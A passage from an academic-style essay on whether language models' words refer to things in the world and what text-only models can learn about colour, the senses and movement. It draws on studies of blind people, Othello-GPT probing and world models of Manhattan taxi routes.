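Ostertag considers whether "water" could refer to H₂O because ordinary speakers defer to chemists, on the idea that chemists apply the word only to pure samples of it. But chemists also ask for glasses of drinking water, and he cites the philosopher Michael Weisberg, who notes that the word's meaning shifts even in the laboratory. A chemist who wants to keep a reaction warm will accept ordinary water, while one whose experiment is sensitive to isotopes may need a more specific kind. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to the right uses by the right experts, and it is hard to see how they could do this without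 any relevant beliefs or abilities.

This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that causal history alone created the link between "water" and H₂O. It is a less serious problem for the claim about models, because neither Luke nor a model has to create the link. English speakers had somehow done so before either of them came across the word. But Ostertag doubts that a newcomer inherits the link just by picking up the word. He accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models could have the right intentions, or if reference didn't require deference to other speakers, but he is not convinced of either.

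*Internalists*, who hold that a word gets its meaning from a concept in the speaker's mind, make a different criticism. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, present their reply to Mandelkern and Linzen as an internalist one. They say that, for externalists, unbroken chains of usage guarantee that "Peano" refers to Peano. Internalists think such a chain doesn't give a word its meaning, and that a model would need suitable concepts of its own. Externalists can answer with the Twin Earth thought experiment, in which speakers with the same beliefs use "water" to refer to different liquids. An internalist can reply that these speakers mean the same thing by "water" and that which liquid it applies to is a separate question. The disagreement is then partly about what to call meaning. But internalists are right to be wary of generalising from names. No one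 introduced "although" by pointing at something and naming it, so a history that explains "Peano" may explain little about much of a model's vocabulary.

### Does borrowing a name take an intention?

Kripke required more than a causal chain. He wrote that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides that it would be a nice name for his pet aardvark lacks that intention, so when he uses the name for his pet, it doesn't refer to Napoleon.

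If referring requires an intention, Mandelkern and Linzen think it must be a very undemanding one. Luke intends to talk about whoever proved incompleteness, and fails, so an intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs doesn't determine whom a name refers to. A child can use names without having thought about reference or speech communities. At most, speakers need an implicit tendency to use words as the people around them do. Mandelkern and Linzen say it is an open question whether models have this tendency, and they warn against expecting more of models than of children.

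The implicit intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require are also undemanding. Luke would have one if the concept of Peano that he acquired by reading explained his use of the name. But they think a model has nothing comparable. The program that splits text into tokens often cuts words at points unrelated to meaning, and training rewards only predictions about tokens. They give the example of asking for directions from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. A New Yorker thinks of the two places, remembers that the F train from Roosevelt Avenue stops near the university, and says so. Whatever words she chose would express the same belief. A model picks each token partly at random and might give an incompatible answer the next time.

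These contrasts are real, but they don't settle the question. Speech has no gaps between most words, and people still learn to pick them out. A person who is unsure of the route may also give different answers on different days. As the line-break example showed, we can't tell from a training objective what forms inside a network. If an implicit intention is just an internal representation that explains how a word is used, whether a model has one is partly an empirical question about its internal states.

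Another response does without intentions. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose that a name a system uses refers to the dominant source of the information the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of a model's information about the name came from a famous boxer, the model would be talking about the boxer even when it told another Muhammad his credit score. This would be a good objection if a model stored one fixed bundle of information per name, but the vector for the name, like the one for "bat", depends on the surrounding text. In a conversation about a bank account, most of the relevant information would come from the customer's records.

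Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why the outputs seem meaningful and why people can learn from them. They suggest that users pretend, usually without noticing, that a competent speaker wrote the text. If a user asks which mammals can fly and the model's answer mentions a bat, the user assumes "bat" means the animal because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant. They call the result "ersatz meaning", which could explain how people learn from chatbots even if the outputs mean nothing.

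### Photocopiers and libraries

A photocopied biography of Shakespeare is about Shakespeare, even though the photocopier has no intentions. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use this example to develop a view they call *bibliotechnism*, which builds on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's comparison of language models to libraries and printing presses. The biographer's words have basic reference because she has beliefs and intentions, and the copies have derivative reference, which comes from her words. A copy can refer even if nobody meant to make it. If a page fell out of the book and blew into a faulty photocopier, the copy would still refer to Shakespeare.

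But models write sentences that nobody has written before, so there is no original to copy. Lederman and Mahowald approach this difficulty through simpler programs. One picks words at random from a collection of texts. Each "Shakespeare" it prints is a copy and refers to the poet. But if it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think the string would mean nothing as a sentence, because the order of the words would be an accident. Another program takes an existing sentence and replaces the name in it with a different one. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is false, and nobody had thought of it before, but it is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the original sentence's grammatical structure.

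They argue that language models preserve a more general feature of their training text, its intelligibility. A rough test is whether a model would produce intelligible text if trained on intelligible text, and gibberish if trained on gibberish. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that this doesn't isolate meaning. As in the relabelling objection, training would have produced the same model if people had meant wildly different things by the same marks, so the model responds only to patterns that normally accompany meaning.

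The same is true of a photocopier, which would have produced the same page whatever the biographer had meant. If photocopies have meaning, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept, then a machine can pass meaning on without being sensitive to it. They can still reply that a photocopier leaves the text intact while a model rearranges it. The disagreement is then about how much a text can be rearranged and still keep its derivative meaning, and the sentence about Obama suggests that at least some rearrangement preserves it.

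Lederman and Mahowald think names that a model invents are a harder problem for bibliotechnism. Suppose a model writes three short poems, gives them made-up names, and then discusses the one it called "Osk". No earlier text used "Osk" for that poem, so the name can't have inherited its reference. One could complicate the theory to cover such cases, but it would be simpler to suppose that the model has beliefs and intentions about the poem. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should treat invented names as some evidence that models have these states. Those who reject interpretationism can reject this conclusion, but they still have to explain what "Osk" refers to.

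### Internal states and what training selects

Coelho Mollo and Millière, who published the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* in February 2026, argue for reference in a different way. They start by asking whether any of a model's internal states are about things in the world, and they take their conditions for this from theories of how brain states represent things. If any are, the outputs that those states help to cause would also be about the world.

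One condition is that the state carries information about the thing. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and some cells in the visual cortex carry information about edges because edges in view make them fire. A text-only model has no such direct connection to the world, but it is trained on text written by people who have one. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium and can think about it only because of other people's words. Unlike people, a text-only model depends on other people's words for everything.

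A representation must be able to be wrong, so carrying information is not enough. Every effect carries information about its cause, but smoke from a machine at a concert doesn't misrepresent anything. The other condition is therefore that some process selected the state because it carries the information, which gives the state the function of carrying it. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept animals with hearts alive. In the same way, evolution favoured the visual cells because they detect edges, so when a drawing makes them respond to an edge that isn't there, the response is an error.

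Next-token prediction doesn't obviously give a model's states functions of this kind, since a model succeeds at it by matching text. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on human feedback can. If judges always choose the more accurate of two answers, and training makes the chosen answers more likely, then an internal state that carries information about, say, which cities are capitals will help the model produce answers that the judges choose. Training will preserve or strengthen the state for that reason. Whether the state fulfils its function then depends on which cities really are capitals. The model doesn't have to be right every time, because a state can have a function and fail to fulfil it.

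The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a comparatively minor stage of training should make the difference between meaning and no meaning, when next-token prediction is what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a system performs and whether its states mean anything are separate questions, since simple animals have states that represent things and a sophisticated machine might have none. They also suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone could select for such states in restricted domains like board games.

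It is less clear that the judges' choices select for information about the world. Judges choose the answer they believe to be accurate, so training equally favours states that carry information about what judges believe. Where the judges are right, the history of selection doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of information, much as the history of "water" didn't distinguish H₂O from oxygen. The same difficulty arises in biology, where philosophers have long argued about whether cells in a frog's eye represent flies or just small dark moving things. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such worries are misguided if a theory of representation is meant to serve scientific explanation. They may be right, but then someone has to show that "capital city" explains a model's behaviour better than "what judges call a capital city", which would require cases where the judges are wrong.

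On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, images and bodies are not sufficient for referential grounding, and if human feedback can provide it to a text-only model, they aren't necessary either. CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, connects words to images, but they doubt that this training gives its states the function of representing anything beyond the match. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a separate controller carries them out. The language model isn't trained on whether the robot succeeds, so its states gain no new functions from the robot's movements. In a blog post about the paper, they add that newer robot models are different because training shapes the models' internal states according to whether their actions work. The verdict on CLIP seems too harsh. If predicting moves can select for states that track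 a game board, it is not obvious why matching captions to photographs of dogs couldn't select for states that track dogs.

On this account, meaning depends so much on history that a perfect duplicate of a trained model could lack it. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to be identical to a trained model's. It would produce the same sentences, but its states would represent nothing, because no process selected them. Mandelkern and Linzen's reasoning suggests a similar conclusion, since no chain of uses would connect the duplicate's "Peano" to Peano. Anyone who can't believe that two identical machines could differ in this way has a reason to reject both arguments.

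One argument can also hold where another fails. A photocopy refers to Peano without any internal representation of him. Coelho Mollo and Millière now suggest that a model's states may have partly "alien" contents, which track whatever was useful in training and don't match human concepts. In that case, the word "Peano" in a model's output could refer to Peano through its public history, while the state that produced it represented something we have no word for.

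### Profiles of reference

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks both approaches treat reference too much like a single line from a word to an object. We can't look into other people's minds to see what their words are attached to, so we judge that somebody is talking about Paris because she can answer questions about it, distinguish it from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and keep to the subject. Rhee calls this structured set of abilities and associations a *referential profile*. People's profiles include perceptions, memories and feelings. A model has at most a derivative profile, which training builds from the relations that human use has left in text. As indirect evidence, Rhee cites research that found patterns of activity inside models corresponding to particular entities.

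This approach seems to allow for degrees, since a profile can be richer or poorer, where the others allow only a yes or no. But Luke is a problem for it if a rich profile is supposed to be what makes a word refer. His only belief about Peano is false, yet he refers to Peano as fully as Peano's biographer does. Rhee presents the account as an extension of externalism, and it works better as one. The chain of uses then explains whom the name refers to, and the profile explains how well a speaker or a model can keep track of him, which a model may do with a far richer profile than Luke's.

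### A false sentence about the right man

If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the model's sentence is, like Luke's, a false statement about Peano. The ants' track isn't false, because it isn't about anyone. Reference makes it possible to be wrong about Peano, but it doesn't make anyone less likely to be wrong. If Luke read a better article, he would stop crediting Peano with Gödel's proof, but he would still be talking about the same man. Further training on better text could correct the model in the same way, without changing who "Peano" refers to.

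Coelho Mollo and Millière's account ties reference more closely to truth, because it requires that training selected an internal state for carrying information about the world. But a state whose function is to record who proved a theorem can record the wrong name, just as a diseased heart can fail to pump blood properly even though that is its function.

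## Colours, smells and movements: what text teaches about experience

Someone blind from birth can use the word "red" to refer to red, much as Luke can refer to Peano, but how much she can know about red is a separate question. John Locke was pessimistic about this. In the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he tells of a blind man who worked hard to find out what colours are and one day announced that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Psychologists have since tested people blind from birth, who, like a text-only model, have to learn about colour mostly from what others say.

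### What blind people know about colour

Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, tested 48 students. Sixteen had been totally blind since they were six months old or younger, sixteen had lost their sight at about fifteen, and sixteen could see. She paired nine colour names in all 36 possible ways and asked each student to rank the pairs by how similar the colours are. A computer program then placed the names on a plane so that the distances between them fitted the rankings as closely as possible. All three groups' rankings produced a circle in roughly the order of the spectrum, from red through yellow, green and blue to violet. The early-blind group's circle matched the others except that gold and yellow had changed places, as had purple and violet.

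The early-blind students varied much more as individuals. The circle accounted for 79% of the variation in the sighted students' rankings but only 44% in the early-blind students' rankings, and just 8% for one of them. Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper had earlier tested six blind adults and found only a cluster of warm colours and a cluster of cool ones. Few of Marmor's early-blind students remembered any lessons about colour. They had learned about colour from conversations about rubies and sunsets, and from advice about what to wear. Marmor adds that grammar contains clues too, since English speakers call some greens bluish but don't call yellows bluish.

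Later experiments from Marina Bedny's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University suggest how blind people learn what things look like. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked blind and sighted people to sort 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The two groups' piles correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, because sighted participants agreed far more on words for the animals' colours than for their shapes. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. For example, a robin is a bird, so it has feathers and wings. This works badly for colour, since sheep, swans and polar bears are all white but have little else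 in common.

The same laboratory then asked about colour directly. Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* that only half of the blind participants said bananas are yellow, while nearly all the sighted ones did. Yet both groups thought two strawberries or two stop signs more likely to share a colour than two books, and they drew similar distinctions among invented objects from an imaginary island. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) mentions a blind participant who said that polar bears are black to help them absorb heat, which is wrong but sensibly reasoned.

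A text-only model has one advantage over these participants. Sighted people seldom say that bananas are yellow, because their listeners can usually see it, but a training corpus is large enough to include the remark many times. Language may even convey some of the links between senses that Locke mocks in his story. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early-blind people, like sighted people, judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly.

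### Helen Keller and "The Frost King"

Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, wrote about things she couldn't perceive. In 1891, when she was eleven, she wrote "The Frost King", in which a king's jewels melt in the sun and colour the autumn leaves. She sent it as a birthday present to Michael Anagnos, the director of the Perkins Institution for the Blind in Boston, who published it. Readers soon noticed that it closely followed "The Frost Fairies" by Margaret Canby, in places almost word for word. A panel from the institution questioned Keller and split evenly on whether she had knowingly deceived Anagnos. A friend had apparently read Canby's book to her three years earlier by spelling the words into her hand, but Keller had no memory of it. She later wrote in her autobiography, "I cannot always distinguish my own thoughts from those I read".

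Unknowingly copying a story is a different fault from using words without knowing what they mean. A sighted child who had seen plenty of autumn leaves could also have unknowingly copied Canby's story. But critics also objected to the visual words in writing that was plainly Keller's own. In the 1930s the psychologist Thomas Cutsforth, who was blind himself, called such language "verbalism". He thought that Keller's education had taught her to value other people's sights and sounds above what she could touch and smell. *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects* (Chauvey, Hatwell and colleagues, 2012) still uses the term for the tendency of people born blind to mention visual attributes.

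Keller had answered this complaint in 1908, in *The World I Live In*. She said she could understand how scarlet differs from crimson because she knew that an orange doesn't smell like a grapefruit. This is a claim about relations. She knew that two things of the same kind can differ slightly, and she had learned from other people that scarlet and crimson do. Marmor's results suggest that she was justified in saying so, but they don't show whether someone can write well about a sunset without having seen one.

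### Asking models about the body

Researchers can test language models on thousands of words at once. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of words with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 raters and the other with 3,500, which had 4,442 English words in common. The ratings covered 18 features. Seven, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is, didn't mention a particular sense or body part. Six concerned the senses (sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body), and five concerned movements of the legs, arms, mouth, head and torso. A typical question was how much people experience "flower" by smelling. When first asked about the senses and movements,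 the models replied that they had no bodies, so the researchers instead asked what human beings experience.

GPT-4's ratings of how pleasant words are had a rank correlation of 0.93 with people's ratings, where 1 means the two rank the words in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm movements. Because people also disagree with each other, Xu and colleagues tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed among themselves. The table counts the features for which they found no credible evidence of lower agreement.

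| Model | No particular sense or body part | Senses | Movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

They also compared whole patterns of similarity. "Pasta" and "roses" both score highly for smell, but pasta is closer to noodles once taste and appearance count too. For each person and each model, the researchers measured how far apart the words were across all the sensory features, then correlated the model's distances with the person's. They did the same for the other two groups of features. With the OpenAI models, agreement was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the features that involve no particular sense, but 0.21 lower for movements. With the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both. So agreement doesn't fall in even steps from one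 group of features to the next. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may describe movements less often than sights or sounds, which seems plausible, since hardly anyone writes down what the torso does when somebody opens a jar.

GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images, and they improved on the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM most on features associated with vision. The strength of that association accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement for the OpenAI pair and 26% for the Google pair. This is weak evidence that images made the difference, because the models differed in other ways that their developers haven't disclosed. On taste, GPT-3.5's agreement with individual people fell short of people's agreement with each other by 2.79 standard deviations. GPT-4's fell short by only 0.05, even though photographs don't convey flavour. Gemini had also trained on images, but its agreement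 fell short by 5.03. Xu and colleagues add that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, performs about as well as GPT-4.

A person with no sense of smell can know that people experience flowers partly by smelling them. A low score on these ratings therefore means that a model fails to report public knowledge about the senses, and a high score wouldn't show that it knows what a flower smells like.

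Some of this public knowledge can be recovered from text even when models' answers don't reflect it. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, used simple regressions to predict people's ratings of words from representations of those words learned from text. The predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.62 on average, with better results for sight and hearing than for taste and smell. Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, did something similar in English and found the smallest errors for taste and smell. The two results probably conflict less than they seem to, because most words have almost nothing to do with taste (the Chinese average was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 5). A method that always predicts a number near zero will therefore make small errors but be useless for ranking the words.

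### Fine-tuning and free association

If the information is there, a little training might bring it out. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings. Before fine-tuning, its ratings for sight correlated at −0.08 with people's, even though the model can take images as input. Fine-tuning on English ratings raised the agreement between the model's overall pattern of similarities and people's from 0.19 to 0.72. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings instead raised agreement on English to 0.58, so the model can't simply have memorised scores for English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet agreement on movements also rose, from about 0.11 to 0.35.

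But the improvement depended heavily on the format. When Wu and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about the senses, its ratings improved much less, and on five of the eleven features they didn't improve at all. If fine-tuning had given the model a better general grasp of the senses, the format should have mattered less. The model probably learned, in part, how people use a rating scale. The ratings also came from people with bodies, so training on them adds those people's testimony in numerical form without giving the model any experience of smell.

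Models also differ from people in what they associate with abstract words. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models by asking what properties or situations came to mind for abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: sensory and motor experience, emotions and other internal states, social life, and verbal associations. When they compared the kinds of answer that models and people gave for the same words, the best model's correlation with people was about 0.38. They estimated that two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models were not reliably closer to people.

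The models did much better when they had to rate words for emotion, touch and similar qualities. The best reached 0.76, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.87, and larger models did score higher on this task. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can report these aspects of a word when asked but don't bring them up unprompted as people do. They also found that base models were moderately closer to people than post-trained models, so some of the gap may come from how developers train chatbots to answer. A model that has learned to write like an encyclopaedia, for example, will tend to define "justice" rather than mention an unfair teacher.

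### Colour circles from text

Comparing colours with each other, as Marmor did, tests knowledge of colour more directly than asking how strongly people see or smell something, and text-only models do well at it. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues took the internal vectors for colour words from models such as BERT. They compared the distances between these vectors with distances in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance approximates how different two colours look. The two sets of distances corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

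Raja Marjieh and colleagues extended the approach beyond colour in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024). They asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, loudnesses, consonants, tastes and timbres, and the ratings correlated with people's for all six. The colour ratings formed the familiar colour circle, and the pitch ratings formed a spiral in which notes an octave apart lie close together. GPT-4's training on images gave it no special advantage with colours. The colour results call for caution because the models received each colour as a code for the amounts of red, green and blue light to mix, so they could have worked out some of the similarities by comparing numbers.

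In a harder test, Genji Kawakita and colleagues (2024) collected similarity judgements about 93 colours from people and from GPT models. They then removed the labels and had an algorithm match the two sets using only the pattern of similarities. The algorithm matched GPT-4's colours very well with those of people who have typical colour vision, and GPT-3.5's less well. If the similarities had formed a perfectly regular circle, rotating it would have given many equally good matches, but human colour similarities are uneven enough to rule most of these out. The relabelling objection still applies, because the match is only between a model's judgements and people's.

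These results are compatible with the poor ratings for movement. People write a lot about which colours resemble each other, in paint catalogues, fashion advice and web design, so a model can learn those relations without any record of what each colour looks like.

### Do models of text and models of images converge?

A stronger claim is that models trained only on text and models trained only on images come to represent the world in the same way. Nobody can compare their vectors directly, because the vectors have different lengths and their individual numbers have no shared meaning. Researchers compare neighbourhoods instead. Take about a thousand pictures with captions. For picture i, let V(i) be the ten pictures that the vision model places nearest to it. Let T(i) be the ten pictures whose captions the language model places nearest to its caption. The score for that picture is the share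 of neighbours in common,

|V(i) ∩ T(i)| / 10,

and averaging over all the pictures gives the score for the two models. Identical neighbourhoods would score 1, and random ones about 0.01.

Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola used this measure in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They found that the better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbourhoods resembled those of vision models. They proposed that models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, because pictures and sentences are both projections of the same world, like the shadows in Plato's cave. Sutskever's remark about text as a shadow is much the same idea. The highest scores were around 0.16, so the two kinds of model shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining difference was noise or something important.

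They also gave a mathematical argument. Under idealised conditions, a model that learns which observations occur together ends up with similarities that depend only on how often the underlying events occur together, whether it observes them through pictures or words. The argument assumes that each kind of observation corresponds one-to-one with the events, so that neither loses information. But "a red apple" loses information about colour, because it describes apples of many shades. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They point out that words may not capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that no picture expresses a belief in freedom of speech.

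If language and vision models arrange things alike, we should be able to match words to pictures without captions. Suppose a language model places "cat" near "dog" and far from "truck", and a vision model sorts photographs into three unlabelled groups, two of them close together. The distant group is probably the trucks. These distances don't distinguish the cats from the dogs, but adding more categories can, since "wolf" should be nearer to "dog" than to "cat". The number of possible matches grows quickly with the number of categories, reaching 3.6 million for ten. Dominik Schnaus, Nikita Araslanov and Daniel Cremers nevertheless found matches well above chance for small sets of categories in *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025). Harnad's dictionary user could make some progress in the same way if she had a pile of unlabelled photographs.

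Recent criticism has narrowed the claim. Megan Tjandrasuwita and colleagues (2025) varied how much information two sources shared, and found that both the alignment between models of those sources and its effect on performance depended on the data. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Sophia Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to millions of items instead of about a thousand, and agreement fell substantially. In a small set, a cat's nearest neighbours may be whatever other cats there are, but in a set of millions the two models have to pick out the same cats from many, and mostly they don't. Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models did not continue the upward trend. Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. After they corrected for this, the convergence on measures of overall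 structure largely disappeared, but there was still significant overlap in which items the models placed close together.

Models of text and images share a coarse arrangement of the world, which is enough to match some categories, but they differ in the finer detail of how things look. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, explain this by comparing language to a community's shared codebook. In their account, text contains the entries and the relations between them, while the senses supply the content. This fits the evidence about colour, but it assumes that meaning has content beyond those relations, which Piantadosi and Hill would dispute.

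### Pure thinkers and Mary's room

Even if text leaves out what the senses supply, a text-only system might still be able to think. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), David Chalmers argues that there could in principle be "pure thinkers", which have no capacity to sense at all. The idea has medieval precedents. Avicenna imagined a man created in mid-air, with no sensations even of his own limbs, and held that he would still know that he existed. A pure thinker could perhaps also do mathematics, but Chalmers accepts that it would be incapable of many other thoughts, including those that depend on knowing what an experience is like. He argues that language models' lack of senses doesn't prove that they can't think, but he doesn't claim that they do.

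This modest conclusion seems right. One could still reply that a pure thinker would need some other source of concepts, perhaps innate ones, and that next-token prediction might not provide it. But anyone who makes that reply has to explain what is wrong with the training, because pointing out that the model can't see is no longer enough.

The best-known argument about what descriptions leave out comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson. In 1982 he imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television, she learns every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in people's eyes and brains when they see a ripe tomato. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded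 that not every fact is physical.

Many philosophers accept that Mary learns something but reject Jackson's conclusion, which he later gave up. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow held that she gains abilities, such as recognising and imagining red, but learns no new facts. Others say that she comes to know an old fact in a new way. Daniel Dennett denied that she learns anything. He argued that if she knew every physical fact, she would notice at once if somebody tried to trick her with a blue banana.

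For text-only models, which of these replies is right matters more than whether physicalism is true. If Mary learns a new fact, or an old one in a way that requires seeing, then no corpus can teach it, because hers was already complete. If she only gains abilities, a model might acquire some of them from a camera. If Dennett is right, a complete enough description could teach what seeing colour is like, but no real corpus comes close to one.

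Mary already knows in her room how red relates to orange, without having seen either. When a person who sees no colour at all ranked the similarities between colour names, the result roughly matched the circle that people with normal vision produce. People with ordinary colour blindness also produce the full circle from the names. But when they rank the similarities between colours they are shown, the circle collapses along the line from red to green. They learned the relations between the names from other people, and those relations don't match what they see.

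Identifying red things takes more than ranking colour names. Marmor expected that her early-blind students, if they gained sight, would be unable to point to the colours whose names they had ranked so well. Mary could sort tomatoes from limes before leaving her black-and-white room if she had an instrument that measured wavelengths and printed a number, but she still wouldn't know what red looks like. A language model connected to a camera can do at least as much as Mary with her instrument. Whether red looks like anything to it depends on whether it has experiences at all. A human-like colour circle can't settle the question, because Marmor's early-blind students produced one too.

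## Othello boards and true statements: what a model's internal states record

People write so much about colours that a model whose colour judgements match theirs could be repeating what they wrote. Board games allow a cleaner test, because a list of moves doesn't describe the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the middle. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so knowing who played on a square isn't enough to know whose disc is there now.

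Their model, Othello-GPT, learned to predict the next move from lists of moves alone. Each of its 60 tokens stood for a square. Nothing in the lists stated that the squares formed a grid, that there were two colours or that discs could change colour. One version learned from about 110,000 championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The version trained on random games ranked an illegal move as most likely 0.01% of the time, the championship version 5.17% and an untrained network 93.29%. Memorised games can't explain this, because when the researchers removed every training game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

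### Reading and editing the board

To test whether the model tracked the board, Li and colleagues used *probes*, simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property off a model's internal states. Here, a probe took the vector the model computed after the latest move and classified each square as black, white or empty. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the numbers in the vector by fixed weights and adds the results. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or so on an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe, a small neural network, got only 1.7% wrong on the version of the model trained on random games. It still got about 25% wrong on the untrained network, so the probe alone couldn't account for the low error.

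A probe can also find information that a model never uses, so Li and colleagues edited the encoded board to test whether the model's predictions depended on it. They stopped the model partway through its computation, adjusted the vector until the probe's output showed a different colour on one square, and let the model continue. Later layers could partly undo the change, so the researchers repeated it through the last five. If the predictions depended on the encoded board, the model should now predict the moves that were legal on the edited board, and it mostly did. It averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed, compared with 2.68 if the edit had made no difference. The edits worked even on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59.

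A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. The model encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A black disc that stays where it is therefore switches between "mine" and "yours" with every move, and a linear probe for "black" has to give the same answer to two opposite patterns. Linear probes trained on "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for probes trained on "black", "white" and "empty". Editing also became simpler, since adding a single vector at each layer was enough to change a disc's owner, with 0.10 errors per position, or to remove a disc, with 0.02.

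The model relies on more than the board. In the second half of a game, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it uses a shortcut, since few squares are still empty by then and most of them are legal moves. Still, the basic result seems robust. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

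### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Legal moves alone can be weak evidence that a model keeps track of the board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a game of Connect Four on a board with 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that chose columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping any record of the board.

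Researchers trained transformers on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, which the data represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with random variations that imitated traffic, and a third from random walks. All three predicted a legal next turn almost every time, and the first found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

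The researchers then tested whether the models accepted the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, when the taxi had the same destination. A model with an accurate map should, because the same onward routes are possible, but the models often didn't. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. When they replaced 10% of turns, the shortest-route model completed a valid route only 6% of the time. Finally, they drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It included streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model had not learned the streets of Manhattan.

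Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal states of the same random-walk model and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from its states with at least 90% accuracy. A linear probe also correctly predicted which intersection a legal move would lead to for 89.2% of moves. They then edited the taxi's encoded position, as Li and colleagues had edited the Othello board. For 94% of the intersections they tested, the model usually chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position.

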